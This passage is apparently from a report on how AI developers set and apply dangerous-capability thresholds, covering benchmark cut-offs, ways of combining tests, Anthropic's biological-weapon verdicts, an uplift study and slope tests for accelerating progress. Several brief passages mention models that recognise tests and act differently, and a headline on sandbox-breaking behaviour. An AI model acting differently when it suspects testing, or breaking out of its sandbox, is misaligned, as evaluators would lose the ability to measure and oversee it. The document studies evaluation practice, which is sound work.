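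The template has blanks for cut-offs on several benchmarks that are cheap to run, including LiveCodeBench for AI research ability. If a model scores below every cut-off and has not been specially trained on biological or chemical data, the developer may treat it as safe with respect to catastrophic risks. Otherwise, the developer must begin more intensive testing. METR calls such benchmarks "only an approximate proxy" for dangerous abilities and sets the cut-offs well below the scores of human experts and of the reference models.

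It is hard to tell from a single published score how much safety margin it includes. Suppose the score is 50% on LiveCodeBench and the test has 400 problems (an invented number), which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If 50% is the level to avoid, and missing the capability is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act from about 46%, or lower if there is also error in converting programming scores to AI research ability. If 50% already includes a margin, the developer can act at 50%. METR's template solves this by having developers publish two scores for each dangerous capability. One is the early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the capability, and the other is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The difference between the two is the safety margin.

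A fixed score also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting risk limits in advance reduces motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and the same applies to scores. Outsiders can also check whether a model has passed 50% much more easily than whether its help to attackers is "significant".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%.

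Anthropic's policy of April 2026 no longer names in advance the evaluations that would show a model has crossed its chemical and biological thresholds. Instead, it requires a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm. Anterola and colleagues describe how this worked for Claude Opus 4.7. In the report that accompanied the model, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It added that, on a literal reading of the higher threshold, "many models already" give the significant help it describes. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the higher threshold, because it thought the literal reading missed the risk the policy was about. The judgement may be right, but nobody could have predicted it from the policy's wording.

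The case for open wording is that any particular test may turn out to be the wrong one. A developer can train for a benchmark or test a model half-heartedly to stay under a score, and programming problems are a poor measure of whether a model can plan and carry out AI research. A developer bound to such a score might have to restrict a harmless model or feel entitled to release a dangerous one. Open wording lets the developer use the best evidence available at the time of the decision. Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be sensible while the science is young, but point out that outsiders then can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

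The law gives companies another reason to avoid numerical cut-offs. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating the frameworks they publish, but not for failing to make those frameworks strict. A company that commits to a cut-off of 50% on a named test therefore takes on a legal risk that it could largely avoid with vaguer language.

The cost rule suggests using fixed scores for early decisions and broader judgement for later ones. If crossing a score only obliges the developer to run more tests, a false alarm costs little and the cost ratio is high. At a ratio of 200, the cut-off in the example with both errors would be about 0.7. A crude test is good enough here if its cut-off is low enough to catch nearly every dangerous model. Withholding a model from release costs much more, and a single benchmark is rarely enough evidence to justify it. For this decision, open wording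 is easier to defend, but the developer should publish the probability at which it would act and its reasons for thinking that the model is below that probability.

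## Combining several tests into one verdict

A cut-off turns one score into a yes or a no, but developers run many tests, and the results often conflict. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model beat human experts on virology questions but fell far short of the company's cut-off on biological weapons questions. The verdict on such a model depends on both the results and the rule for combining them.

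### Any test, all tests or a majority

Suppose a developer has five tests. Each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless model and a 90% chance of catching a dangerous one, and the tests err independently of one another. If the developer acts whenever any test raises an alarm, it will almost never miss a dangerous model, because all five tests would have to fail at once. But the chance of at least one false alarm is

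$$1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%$$

If the developer acts only when all five tests raise an alarm, false alarms practically disappear, but the chance of catching a dangerous model falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Acting when at least three of the five raise an alarm catches 99% of dangerous models, with false alarms for 0.1% of harmless ones.

A developer can also keep the "any" rule and make each test stricter. If each test has a false alarm rate of 1%, the five together have a rate of about 5%. Each test alone would catch only about 73% of dangerous models, assuming errors follow a bell curve, but the chance that all five miss a given dangerous model is below 1%.

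These figures hold only if all five tests measure the same ability, and often they don't. If the tests cover five different routes to the same harm, one success is enough to worry about, and "any" is the right rule no matter how many harmless models it flags. If they cover five skills that an attacker needs together, "all" fits better, since a model that lacks one of them can't do the whole job. Even then, the attacker might get the missing skill from a colleague or a textbook.

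One of Anthropic's biology tests has this second structure. A design has to meet two requirements at once. Every model in the Opus 4 evaluation could meet one or the other, but none could meet both. Giving half marks for each requirement would make these models look halfway to passing, even though none of them could do the task.

### Averages and probabilities

Averaging the scores uses more information than counting alarms, because it takes account of how far each score is from its cut-off. It works well for tests that measure the same ability on a common scale. In the earlier example, a test had a standard error of 0.3, and a developer that thought a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm needed a safety margin of 0.5. Averaging five independent tests of that quality reduces the standard error to 0.13 and the margin to 0.22. More precise tests should get more weight.

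A Bayesian update combines the test results into a probability that the model is over the threshold. It starts with the odds before testing and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each result. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that result is for a model over the threshold than for one under it. Suppose the prior probability is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and two tests each give a result with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the tests are independent, the odds become 25 to 9, a probability of 74%.

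The same method shows how little a saturated test adds. Suppose 95% of dangerous models beat experts on a knowledge test, but so do 80% of harmless ones. Beating the experts has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises a 10% probability that a model is dangerous to about 12%. Failing to beat them has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers that probability to under 3%. Under the "any" rule, such a test would flag almost every new model.

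The weakness of the Bayesian method is that the ratios have to come from expert judgement, like the harm estimates discussed earlier.

### Errors that tests share

All these gains depend on the tests making different mistakes. If two tests always err together, the second adds no information. Two results that each have a likelihood ratio of 5 would then raise the probability from 10% to only 36%, compared with 74% if their errors were independent.

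Most tests will fall between these extremes. For n equally precise tests whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, an average is worth as much as an average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. Five tests with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2 independent ones. More tests of the same sort hardly help, since even a thousand would be worth no more than 1.25. The safety margin in the example would be 0.46, close to the 0.5 for a single test.

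The table shows how the same correlation affects the rules that count alarms, again assuming that errors follow a bell curve. A single test has a false alarm rate of 5% and a catch rate of 90%.

| Developer acts on | False alarms, independent errors | Crossings caught, independent errors | False alarms, correlation of 0.8 | Crossings caught, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 23% | 99.999% | 12% | 97% |
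| Three alarms of five | 0.1% | 99% | 4% | 92% |
| Five alarms of five | 0.00003% | 59% | 1% | 79% |

When the tests' errors are correlated, requiring three alarms out of five is barely better than using one test. Correlation weakens the "any" rule most at its main purpose, catching dangerous models. The rule misses one dangerous model in 100,000 when errors are independent, but about one in 36 when they are correlated.

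Errors shared between tests are more harmful when developers rule a capability out than when they take precautions. In the example above, the two probabilities of danger, 36% and 74%, are both well above the 4.8% at which a developer with a cost ratio of 20 should add safeguards, so it would add them either way. Now suppose the prior is 50% and two tests give reassuring results, each five times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If the tests are independent, the probability of danger falls to 3.8%, and the developer can go without safeguards. If they are redundant, it falls only to 17%, and the developer should still add safeguards.

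Shared errors are likely in practice. Testers who fail to bring out a model's abilities on one test will probably fail on the others too. Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety claims, reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with a better set-up, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. A model that recognises tests could also behave differently on all of them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of Anthropic's newest models than in that of other recent Claude models.

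Tests can also share the people who write and mark them. The consultancy Deloitte wrote, ran or marked all or part of four of the seven kinds of test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4's lower biological threshold. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped with three, one of them jointly with Deloitte. If either is wrong about what limits attackers, several results will be wrong in the same direction. All seven also tested only what a model or its user can put into words or computer files, not work at a laboratory bench.

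Nobody knows how correlated the tests' errors are. Developers can't infer this from scores that rise together as models improve, so they have to guess. A cautious guess would count a set of written tests from the same few suppliers as one or two independent tests.

### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for biological and similar weapons. The lower one covered significant help to people with basic technical training, and the higher one covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. The company uses most of its tests to rule a capability out and harder ones to rule it in.

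The most elaborate test for the lower threshold was an uplift trial on written plans. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte marked the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times), and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

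Anthropic reported these results in the two models' system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a release. The table lists them with the results of other tests for the lower threshold.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on written plans | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
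| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out, over 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 64% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Not reached | Reached on three |

Anthropic decided that it could rule out the lower threshold for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, and released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Both models had crossed the same three rule-out lines and stayed below the same three others, so counting crossed lines could not have separated them. A rule that required safeguards if any line was crossed would have applied to both models, and a rule that required them only if all lines were crossed would have applied to neither. The models differed in how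 far their scores were from the lines and in what Deloitte's specialists reported after questioning them for three days. The specialists found a substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process and only a small improvement from Sonnet 4.

The uplift trial supports the precaution more strongly than its headline figure alone does. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 is below the threshold of 2.8, but the groups were small. The system card gives the group averages with a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If that margin is the spread between individual participants, and each group had nine of them, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, while Sonnet 4's ends at about 2.5. The trial would then show that Sonnet 4 is below the threshold and leave Opus 4 in doubt, as Anthropic concluded. If the margins are instead 95% intervals for the averages, Sonnet 4's uplift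 could be as high as 3.0, and the trial can't rule out that either model is above the threshold.

Some of the lines are hard to defend. With the internet group at 25%, a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that this makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range. The line of 27 out of 33 is similarly demanding, because a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half the questions, which is roughly what both models did. To reach the line, a model would have to be much better than an expert, although the threshold is about helping people with basic training.

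Ho and Berg nevertheless think the precaution was largely justified. They reviewed eight developers' biological tests and concluded that low scores are reassuring, while high scores are ambiguous. By mid-2025, models scored high on nearly all the public tests. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, but also nothing that ruled it out.

Few other developers had comparable evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed one such trial by Anthropic and none by the six other companies it compared, though Meta had run one on an older model, Llama 3.

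### Similar scores, different verdicts

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published results for their own models within a few months of Anthropic. In April 2025, OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. One test was close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which meant o3 was still below the High level. OpenAI's precautions for GPT-5 came later that year.

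Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and may have equalled them on the other three, though the comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks. That is close to an "all" rule, under which one remaining bottleneck keeps a model below the threshold.

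Three companies had models that scored at or above expert level on most of their knowledge tests. One company took precautions, one announced that its model was nearly at its threshold, and one reported that its model had not reached its threshold. The models and tests were different, and each company had other evidence, so all three verdicts may have been right. But the published scores do not explain why the verdicts differed.

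The version of a test can affect the verdict as much as the rule for combining results. OpenAI used an easier form of the virology questions, in which a model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later gave both models the harder form, in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder form when OpenAI released its report.

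### The separate verdict on novel weapons

After Opus 4, the difficult question for Anthropic was whether a model had reached the higher threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, left little doubt that the tests for the lower threshold could no longer rule it out. The model scored 48% on the virology questions, more than twice the experts' average, and above 80% on both long virology tasks. Anthropic kept the safeguards for the lower threshold in place and spent much of its biology evaluation on the higher one.

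Results on several tests for the higher threshold were also no longer reassuring. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% on a set of unusual biology problems on which people with doctorates had scored 14%, and 73% on a data-analysis test on which experts had scored 62%. It crossed the rule-out line on three of six computational tasks.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a detailed laboratory plan for a difficult virology task. Unlike the trial for Opus 4, it used more expert participants and tested for a higher threshold. Anthropic decided beforehand that either of two results would count as a warning: an uplift of more than 2 times in the average score, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical mistakes, out of a possible 18, in plans written with the model's help. Opus 4.5 did not reach the warning level, and Anthropic concluded that the model did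 not need the safeguards for the higher threshold.

An "any" rule applied to the whole set of tests would have given the opposite verdict. Anthropic did not use one because it regarded the data-analysis test as an early signal with no specific tie to weapons, and had never accepted the unusual biology problems as strong evidence for ruling the threshold out. These are reasonable grounds for discounting high scores, but they left the verdict based largely on one small trial, three computational tasks and the opinions of outside specialists.

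The company described its method more openly in the Opus 4.5 card than in the Opus 4 card. It added that even a rule-in result does not settle the matter, and that the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide by considering "the totality of the evidence".

By April 2026, Anthropic was using two new thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, concludes that the model has probably crossed CB-1 and has not crossed CB-2. Treating a model as past CB-1 has since become routine, and Anthropic did so even for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is not in its strongest line of models.

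Some later verdicts relied on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons save a great deal of testing. But if the verdict on the stronger model was wrong, every verdict that depends on it is wrong too, so the error is shared across models rather than across tests.

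Anthropic changed CB-2 in the spring, after conceding that many models met a literal reading of the old wording. That wording covered models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new version of the policy sets a stricter condition, that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic calls this a clarification.

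Rewording a threshold can change the verdict on any model that falls between the old wording and the new. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's position in its August 2026 risk report. The company said its models may significantly help relevant attackers, which was the old test, but do not "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which is the new one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but no test result had to change for those models to end up below the threshold.

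In its latest verdict, Anthropic again placed a model below CB-2, this time Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams worked with the model on demanding but harmless research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one group and 14 of the 16 in the other thought the task was impossible within 16 hours without the model.

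If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the teams about seven times as fast. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic did not state what higher numbers would have changed it.

### A rule that requires every criterion

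Some researchers have tried to write down the whole rule before collecting data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for who takes part, which attacks the study covers and what counts as uplift. The researchers, from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, applied the rule to a frontier model before its release.

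The study was far larger than Anthropic's trials. It collected plans from 527 participants with little or no training in the relevant science, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each area, one group planned with only internet access, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design let the researchers measure separately how much the model helps people write a plan and how much it helps them improve one. Experts then rated each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

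A finding of material uplift requires a statistically significant improvement on at least one of the rated measures. The improvement must be at least 10% of the measure's range and appear in both new and revised plans. Testing many measures makes false alarms more likely. If there were, say, 30 measures, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 79%. The researchers limit this risk with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons.

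The overall verdict then requires material uplift and three more results:

- Experts rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction.
- At least 70% of them draw on interactive technical instruction from the model.
- The plans' estimated chance of success exceeds a level based on past real attempts.

| Area | Expert-level instruction | Material uplift | Reliability level reached |
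|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | In part |
| Biological | 19% | No | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | No |

The model met the criterion for interactive instruction in all four areas, with results of 96% to 98%. It met every criterion only in the radiological area. Amazon added safeguards in that area before wider release, and in a repeat of the study the model no longer exceeded the limits.

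The result is a reason not to treat expert-level answers as proof of uplift. The model gave such answers in all four areas, but the study confirmed in only one of them that people with the model wrote materially better plans than people with a search engine. The "all" rule flagged only that area, while an "any" rule would have flagged all four.

The "all" rule also makes real uplift easier to miss. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement in new plans and an independent 80% chance of detecting one in revised plans, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. And some attackers might need help only with writing a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of uplift sometimes moved in opposite directions, which suggests that each should trigger safeguards on its own.

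The four criteria provide fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. Two were met in every area, so they don't help distinguish between areas. The reliability criterion uses experts' estimates of success, which are also among the measures of material uplift. If the experts were too impressed by well-written plans, the error would affect both criteria. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are forecasts. Laboratory trials would be needed to test whether novices can do the practical work.

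Despite these faults, an outsider can check the verdict against the rule and see which criterion decided it. The 10% and 70% limits came from discussions with experts and could easily have been different, but they are published, so other researchers can recalculate the result with other limits.

### Fixed rules and overall judgement

Stein-Perlman complains that companies publish strong capability results in their system cards and then declare a model safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. OpenAI did not explain why o3's expert-level scores meant it was "on the cusp". Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was harmless. Stein-Perlman also found that when Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 3.7, it declared its general laboratory biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. It then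 reported that its next models were below the threshold on the same test, without mentioning the earlier statement.

Reed and colleagues found something similar using a more systematic method. They compared the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available at the time, with 23 criteria for good reporting. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, one of which was to state concretely what results would prove the company's conclusion wrong. The comparison covered question-and-task tests but not uplift trials, for which Anthropic did give cutoffs.

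Developers have a serious case for using overall judgement instead of a fixed rule. Some high scores overstate what a model can do. On the computational biology tasks for Opus 4, for example, Anthropic found that models could get very high scores by finding the answers in published papers, although the tasks were meant to test whether they could analyse something new. A fixed rule would have counted those scores in full. The people who write a rule also can't anticipate which tests will saturate, and a rule that counts how many tests cross their thresholds would treat five copies of the same weak test as five warnings. Company staff who read the transcripts can correct for these problems. They may also know of results too sensitive to publish, which Anthropic shares with some outside partners.

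Anterola and colleagues support this view, although they would prefer numerical limits. They want common limits that outsiders can audit, because a company with vague limits can loosen them under competitive pressure and still claim to meet its commitments. But they found the evidence in biology too thin to justify a number.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data "and then we vibe", but adds that it usually leads to good decisions. That may be true, but it is hard to test because no one learns afterwards whether a model was really over the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he is more worried that a company will change a threshold when its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and the history of CB-2 fits that description.

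As evidence accumulates, overall judgement also tends to lean towards finding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. For weapons thresholds, a developer needs signs of ability at nearly every step to conclude that a model has crossed, but only one remaining weakness to conclude that it hasn't. Specialists who look hard at a model will nearly always find a weakness. For Opus 4 it was critical mistakes in the plans, and for Mythos 5.2 it was poor judgement about novelty. These weaknesses were real, but a developer that accepts whichever weakness is left is applying an "all" rule without having chosen it, and will miss many crossings as a result.

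A developer could commit to a plan before testing without giving up its judgement. It could publish its starting probability, name the few tests the verdict will depend on, and estimate how much each possible result would change the probability. It could also list which tests share a supplier, format or set-up, and count each such group as one test. For Mythos 5.2, this would have meant announcing what feasibility score, or how many working days saved, would have put the model over CB-2. If the company later discounted a high score because the answers had leaked, it could explain the change, and readers would know that the original plan had supported the opposite conclusion. The numbers would be rough guesses, but outside experts could dispute a likelihood ratio of 5 much more easily than "the totality of the evidence".

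## Thresholds on the rate of progress

All the verdicts so far were about whether a model is good enough at something to be dangerous. A few thresholds instead concern the speed of progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes one, and Anthropic checks each strong new model against another. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, its threshold is crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", probably because AI is automating AI research. In practice, the company interprets the second condition as a sustained doubling, caused by AI, of its own pace of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revised the threshold again in August.

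Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other threshold. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to show whether its pace has doubled and, if so, whether AI is the reason.

### The ratio of two slopes

Anthropic introduced its main test with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It uses the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes the highest-scoring setting of each of its models, drops any model that did not set a new high, and plots the rest against time. Analysts then pick a break, fit one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divide the slopes:

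$$R = \frac{b_{\text{late}}}{b_{\text{early}}}$$

An R of 1 means that the pace of progress has not changed, and an R of 2 means that it has doubled. For Mythos Preview, R was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models was used as the breakpoint.

In the system card for its next release, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported how far Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were from the earlier trend. The line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

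A single model that far above the line produces a wide range of ratios. If the late line starts on the old trend at the break and passes through the new model, then

$$R = 1 + \frac{g}{b\,T}$$

where g is the gap above the old trend, b is the old slope and T is the time since the break in years. With a gap of 5.8 points and a slope of 13.6, R is 3.6 if the break was two months earlier and 1.9 if it was six months earlier. That is close to the range Anthropic reported, so much of the range probably reflects the choice of break.

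The formula also helps distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and progress then returned to its old pace, the gap stays at 5.8 while T grows, so R falls to 1.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. If the pace doubled, the gap keeps widening and R stays at 2.

The next few models looked more like what follows a jump, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both on the old trend. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes this to Mythos Preview being a larger model that could make use of its extra size. Neither Opus model lowered R, because the test counts only models that set a record and neither beat Mythos Preview. This rule stops a run of cheap models from hiding an acceleration, but it also discards some of the best evidence on whether the speed-up extends beyond the largest models.

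Claude Opus 5 then became the first Opus model above the trend, scoring 162.1 with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3. Including it would probably have lowered the late slope, since it came later and scored less than a point higher. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration but called the evidence inconclusive.

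### Why two versions of the index disagreed

Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's public index, a score in line with the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared this with Anthropic's version of the index, where the model represented about six months of progress in two months.

The two readings are less independent than they look. Epoch AI had not published a score, so the outsiders rescaled Anthropic's numbers to fit the public index. The readings differ mainly in the trend they compare the model with. Epoch AI's trend includes OpenAI's and Google's models, and Anthropic had been behind, so catching up would look like acceleration against Anthropic's trend but like ordinary progress against the industry's. For example, if the industry's best models were due to reach 155 and Anthropic's were due to reach 150, a new Anthropic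 model at 156 would be six points above the company's trend but one point above the industry's.

An error in the anchor may have contributed. Todd was told that Anthropic had set the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, whereas Epoch AI uses the original, which made Anthropic's numbers too high. A mistake like this shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it makes comparisons with Epoch AI's trend unreliable but doesn't change the ratio of slopes. By Opus 5, Anthropic was anchoring its scale to the original version.

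Measured acceleration also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version has more coding and long autonomous tasks, while mathematics drives the top scores on Epoch AI's. On a version of the index built only from cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A company can therefore raise or lower its measured acceleration through its choice of tests, even if every score is correct.

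Anthropic's threshold is better measured against the company's own trend than the industry's, because it concerns whether AI has sped up research inside the company. The industry's trend is still useful for checking whether Anthropic has only caught up with other developers.

### The wait before a doubling shows

Suppose the index has been rising by 15 points a year and the slope suddenly doubles to 30. Suppose also that single readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. (These numbers are invented, though Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5, about 4 points either way, implies a similar scatter.) An analyst who wants to avoid false alarms might wait for a reading 4 points above the old line. The true gap grows by 15 points a year, so it reaches 4 points after

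$$\frac{4}{15}\ \text{years} \approx 3.2\ \text{months}$$

At that moment, a reading has only a 50% chance of being above 4. The chance reaches 95% when the true gap is about 7.3 points, which takes nearly six months to develop.

Detecting that the pace has changed is easier than confirming that it has doubled. If the pace has in fact doubled, and the analyst knows the old trend line exactly and gets one reading every two months, then after six months the 95% interval for R, the new pace divided by the old, runs from about 1.6 to 2.4. The analyst can rule out an unchanged pace but can't tell 1.7 from 2. After a year, the interval narrows to about 1.8 to 2.2, but by then the company has made progress that would have taken two years at the old pace.

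A developer can shorten the wait by testing models as soon as it finishes training them, which is sometimes months before release. It can also act before it is sure of the doubling. If missing the doubling would be far worse than a false alarm, the developer should respond to an R well below 2, just as it should lower the cut-off for any other score in that situation.

### Does a point mean the same everywhere on the scale?

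A deeper objection to thresholds on speed is that they compare the sizes of two gains, so one point must stand for the same amount of capability at 130 as at 160. A threshold on a level only needs a scale that puts models in the right order. If someone stretched parts of that scale and moved the cut-off along with it, the same models would still be above the cut-off.

The same models, in the same order, can show steady progress on one scale and accelerating progress on another. For example, if three hypothetical models released a year apart score 130, 145 and 160, progress is steady at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's rough figure is that every 5 points doubles the time horizon, so if the first model has a horizon of 10 minutes, the second has 80 and the third 640. Measured in minutes, progress is eight times as fast in the second year, with a gain of 560 compared with 70 in the first.

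We cannot tell from the index which picture is right. Its intervals depend on the assumed logistic curve, and the straight line that fitted Ho and colleagues' scores about as well would space the models differently. The tests also change over time. Researchers may respond to a new kind of model by writing many tests of what it does well. If those tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, the scale may bend at about the same date as the models' progress appears to. Time horizons might bend there as well, since METR's suite joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. Agreement between the two measures would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

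The best reply is that a sudden change of slope survives any smooth stretching of the scale. If y is the index and f(y) is some other measure that rises with it, then

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(y) = f'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}$$

The value of y is almost the same just before and just after the break, so f′(y) is too, and it cancels out of the ratio of the two rates. If the rate of progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, it also doubles on the scale of time horizons, which go from doubling every four months to doubling every two. A smooth distortion of the scale can't create a sudden change in slope, though it can turn a straight line into a curve.

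The threshold can also be defined in terms of time. "Two years of progress in one" can mean that models reached a level in half the time they would have needed without AI's help. Comparing two dates for reaching the same level only requires a scale that ranks models in the right order.

The reply supports the idea of a rate threshold better than it supports the measurements. Nobody can observe how long a company would have taken without AI, and estimating it by extending the old line again assumes equal intervals. Analysts also have to measure slopes over many months, during which the models move well up the scale. Adding a batch of new tests can also bend the scale itself. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and refitted the index as of each past release date, and found that the bend remained but its size "varies significantly". Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview,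 which made that model's score less certain. A stricter check would use only tests that existed before the bend and were neither trivial nor impossible for models on both sides of it.

### Finding the cause of a bend

Even a real doubling in the rate of progress may have nothing to do with automated research, and there is a recent example. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, repeatedly fitting each curve to earlier data and scoring its predictions of the next six months. On three measures (the public index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests), progress had clearly sped up. The best description was one line for models trained to reason step by step and another for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, the machine-learning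 test WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

That speed-up began in 2024, when AI could do far less AI research than in 2026. A slope ratio with its break in 2024 might well have exceeded 2 and set off the alarm for the wrong reason.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress in the case of Mythos Preview. One was that staff said in interviews that they had made the main advances without significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits it is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Another was that several early claims of a major research contribution by Mythos Preview turned out to be overstated when staff checked them. In some of these cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. But staff checked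 only claims that AI had done a lot, so they could not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

The third reason is that the slope reflects the help of earlier models, because Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself. This is true, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it supports the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already sped up the company's research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

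Anthropic's fourth reason is that a gain in staff productivity produces a smaller gain in overall progress, and how much smaller depends on how one converts productivity into progress.

Todd's simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have trained a much larger model. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may be about five times as large. A jump in size like that would bring forward progress that was due later, and the company could not repeat it every few months.

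### Tests and surveys of automated research

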